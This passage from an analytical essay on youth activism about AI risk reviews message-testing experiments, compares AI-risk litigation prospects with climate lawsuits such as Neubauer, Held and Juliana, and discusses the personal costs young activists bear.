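Because people had to choose between messages, the results show only which ones they preferred. Even the last-place message could persuade some people, and the results don't show whether the top one would lead anyone to call a senator. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but often thought it was up to them to retrain, and they seldom connected the problem with politics. Each theme also had only three messages, so one badly received line about an AI therapist pulled down the average for mental health.

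Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies social movements, tested 11 arguments on 3,467 British adults in a randomised trial in 2026. It measured how willing people were to act after reading about a particular harm. Environmental damage scored highest, and on an index that set its score at 100, job losses scored 58 and extinction 14. In ZNetwork's *The data center fight is going global*, the lab adds that anger was more strongly linked to action than fear was.

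The lab and the Seismic Foundation, which led the American test, both want to mobilise the public, and the ZNetwork article includes an appeal for donors to fund campaigns against data centres. That is a reason for other researchers to repeat the work. Still, the two tests used different methods in different countries, and their results agreed on extinction. The results differed on jobs, and the American test didn't cover environmental harm.

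Neither experiment tested the generational argument. "Protect children from chatbots" is about a vulnerable age group, and "AI could kill everyone" applies to all ages. To test whether "our generation will inherit this" works, a campaigner could show people that argument and one about extinction, attributing each at random to a 17-year-old or a 60-year-old. This would be fairly cheap and would separate the effect of the speaker's age from the effect of the argument.

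Other experiments suggest that campaigners needn't choose between warning about catastrophe and warning about present harms. Neuroscience News' *People Worry More About Today's AI Harms Than Future Catastrophes* describes research in which more than 10,000 people read different accounts of AI. Stories about catastrophe made people more worried about it without distracting them from problems such as bias and disinformation, though present harms worried them more. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports a study of 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia, in which stories about identifiable victims of AI harm raised concern more than stories told through statistics. On this evidence, the story of one teenager, such as Sewell Setzer III, should move people more than a claim about a whole generation.

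Trippenbach and colleagues hope that public anger about jobs and children will create demand for broader rules on AI. That might happen, but neither experiment shows it. A town that blocks a data centre to save its water does not limit what companies may train elsewhere. Campaigners who privately worry most about extinction but talk only about jobs could also lose people's trust if the difference became obvious.

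### Three climate lawsuits

Young climate activists have also taken the generational argument to court, where they don't need to persuade a majority. Three well-known cases ended very differently:

| Case | Harm | Legal duty | What the claimants wanted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neubauer v. Germany | A nearly exhausted carbon budget | Constitutional freedoms and a duty to protect the environment | Stronger climate targets | Partly won, 2021 |
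| Held v. Montana | Smoke, heat and other local damage | A constitutional right to a healthy environment | An end to a ban on considering emissions | Won, 2023; upheld, 2024 |
| Juliana v. United States | Similar damage across the country | A claimed constitutional right to a stable climate | A national plan to phase out fossil fuel emissions | Dismissed |

The German case depended on how much carbon dioxide the country could still emit. Government advisers had estimated that it could emit 6.7 billion tonnes from 2020 onward and still do its share under the Paris climate agreement. A 2019 law would have let Germans use up nearly all of that by 2030. People would then have had to cut emissions so fast that they would lose many ordinary freedoms, because almost everything they did still produced some carbon dioxide.

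Germany's constitutional court held that the country's climate law left too much of the burden of cutting emissions to the future and already threatened the freedom of the young people who had sued. The court relied on the rights of living people, so it didn't need to decide whether the unborn have any. It rejected the plaintiffs' claim that the government had failed in its duty to protect them from climate change itself. It ordered parliament to set out how emissions would fall after 2030. Within months parliament had done so and moved the deadline for climate neutrality from 2050 to 2045.

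In Montana, 16 young people challenged a law that stopped officials from considering greenhouse gases when they reviewed projects such as mines and power stations. They relied on the state constitution, which promises a "clean and healthful environment" to present and future generations. A judge could simply strike the law down. Their victory was limited, because officials can consider a coal mine's emissions and still approve the mine.

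The 21 young plaintiffs in Juliana v. United States asked the courts to order a federal plan to phase out fossil fuel emissions. In 2020 a federal appeals court accepted that climate change was harming them and that there was evidence the government had contributed to it. But two of the three judges thought designing and supervising such a plan was a job for Congress and the president. The case ended in 2025, when the Supreme Court declined to hear it.

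A similar case about catastrophic risk from AI would be weak at present. Germany's advisers calculated how much more carbon the country could emit before reaching a limit, but no official body has done the same for AI risk, and experts disagree widely about the chance of disaster. The US Constitution contains no right to safe technology. A claimant who asked a judge to stop the race to superintelligence would face the same problem as the claimants in Juliana.

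The German reasoning suggests one possible argument. If companies release dangerous models that nobody can recall, a later government may have to monitor everyone's computers to prevent attacks. Young people could say that lax rules now would leave them less free later. A court would still want much better evidence that this would happen.

Lawsuits over chatbots are more promising because the plaintiffs can name an injured child, a company's duty to sell safe products and a sum of money. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of the case brought by Sewell Setzer's mother to go ahead. In March 2026 jurors in California held Meta and YouTube responsible for harm to a child caused by their addictive design. But these are ordinary injury claims, and a judge doesn't have to accept the generational argument to uphold them.

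State laws on frontier AI also create duties that a court could enforce, such as publishing a safety plan. But under California's SB 53, only the attorney general can sue for penalties, so a worried 19-year-old would have to persuade the attorney general to act.

### What it costs the young

Young activists attract a particular kind of contempt. Ayalon and Roy cite research which found that people portrayed the youth climate movement as a whim of young people who knew very little. After the Parkland school shooting, conspiracy theorists accused the survivors of being paid "crisis actors". In June 2018 a hoax call sent armed police to the home of one survivor, David Hogg.

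Uscinski, DeWitt and Atkinson argue that the conspiracy theories helped the students by keeping them in the news. They may be right about the publicity, but being the target of conspiracy theories is a terrible way for a teenager to get it. OpenAI's subpoena to Encode also brought publicity, but Encode had lawyers to deal with the subpoena, which a school chapter would not have had.

Exhaustion is harder to measure. In 2021 Caroline Hickman and colleagues surveyed 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries, and more than 45% said their feelings about climate change harmed their daily lives. The survey doesn't show that activism makes this distress worse, and activism probably helps some people. But a student who expects extinction within two years has little reason to protect a degree or a career. Laiba Rehman, who put a degree on hold, will have made a serious sacrifice if the forecast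 is wrong.

Adults can also applaud the young instead of doing what they ask. In 1992 the 12-year-old Severn Cullis-Suzuki told world leaders at a UN summit in Rio de Janeiro, "You grown-ups say you love us", and challenged them to act accordingly. *Children and youth in the climate crisis* compares this with Thunberg's very similar 2018 speech and concludes that little had changed. That is slightly unfair, since governments had signed the Paris agreement in between, but global carbon dioxide emissions had also risen by more than half.

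In 2019, Thunberg told American senators, "Please save your praise. We don't want it." Politicians in the Norwegian county of Trøndelag went beyond praise and responded to school strikes by holding a workshop with young people to inform a new climate strategy. *Promoting Intergenerational Justice Through Participatory Practices* warns that even a workshop like this is tokenism if nobody takes the results seriously.

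A reputation for being young also doesn't last. Thunberg was 15 when she began her strike and is now 23. Revanur will soon be too old for her talks with senators to seem remarkable. But Encode no longer depends on its founder's age, and its lawyers should get better at their work as they get older.
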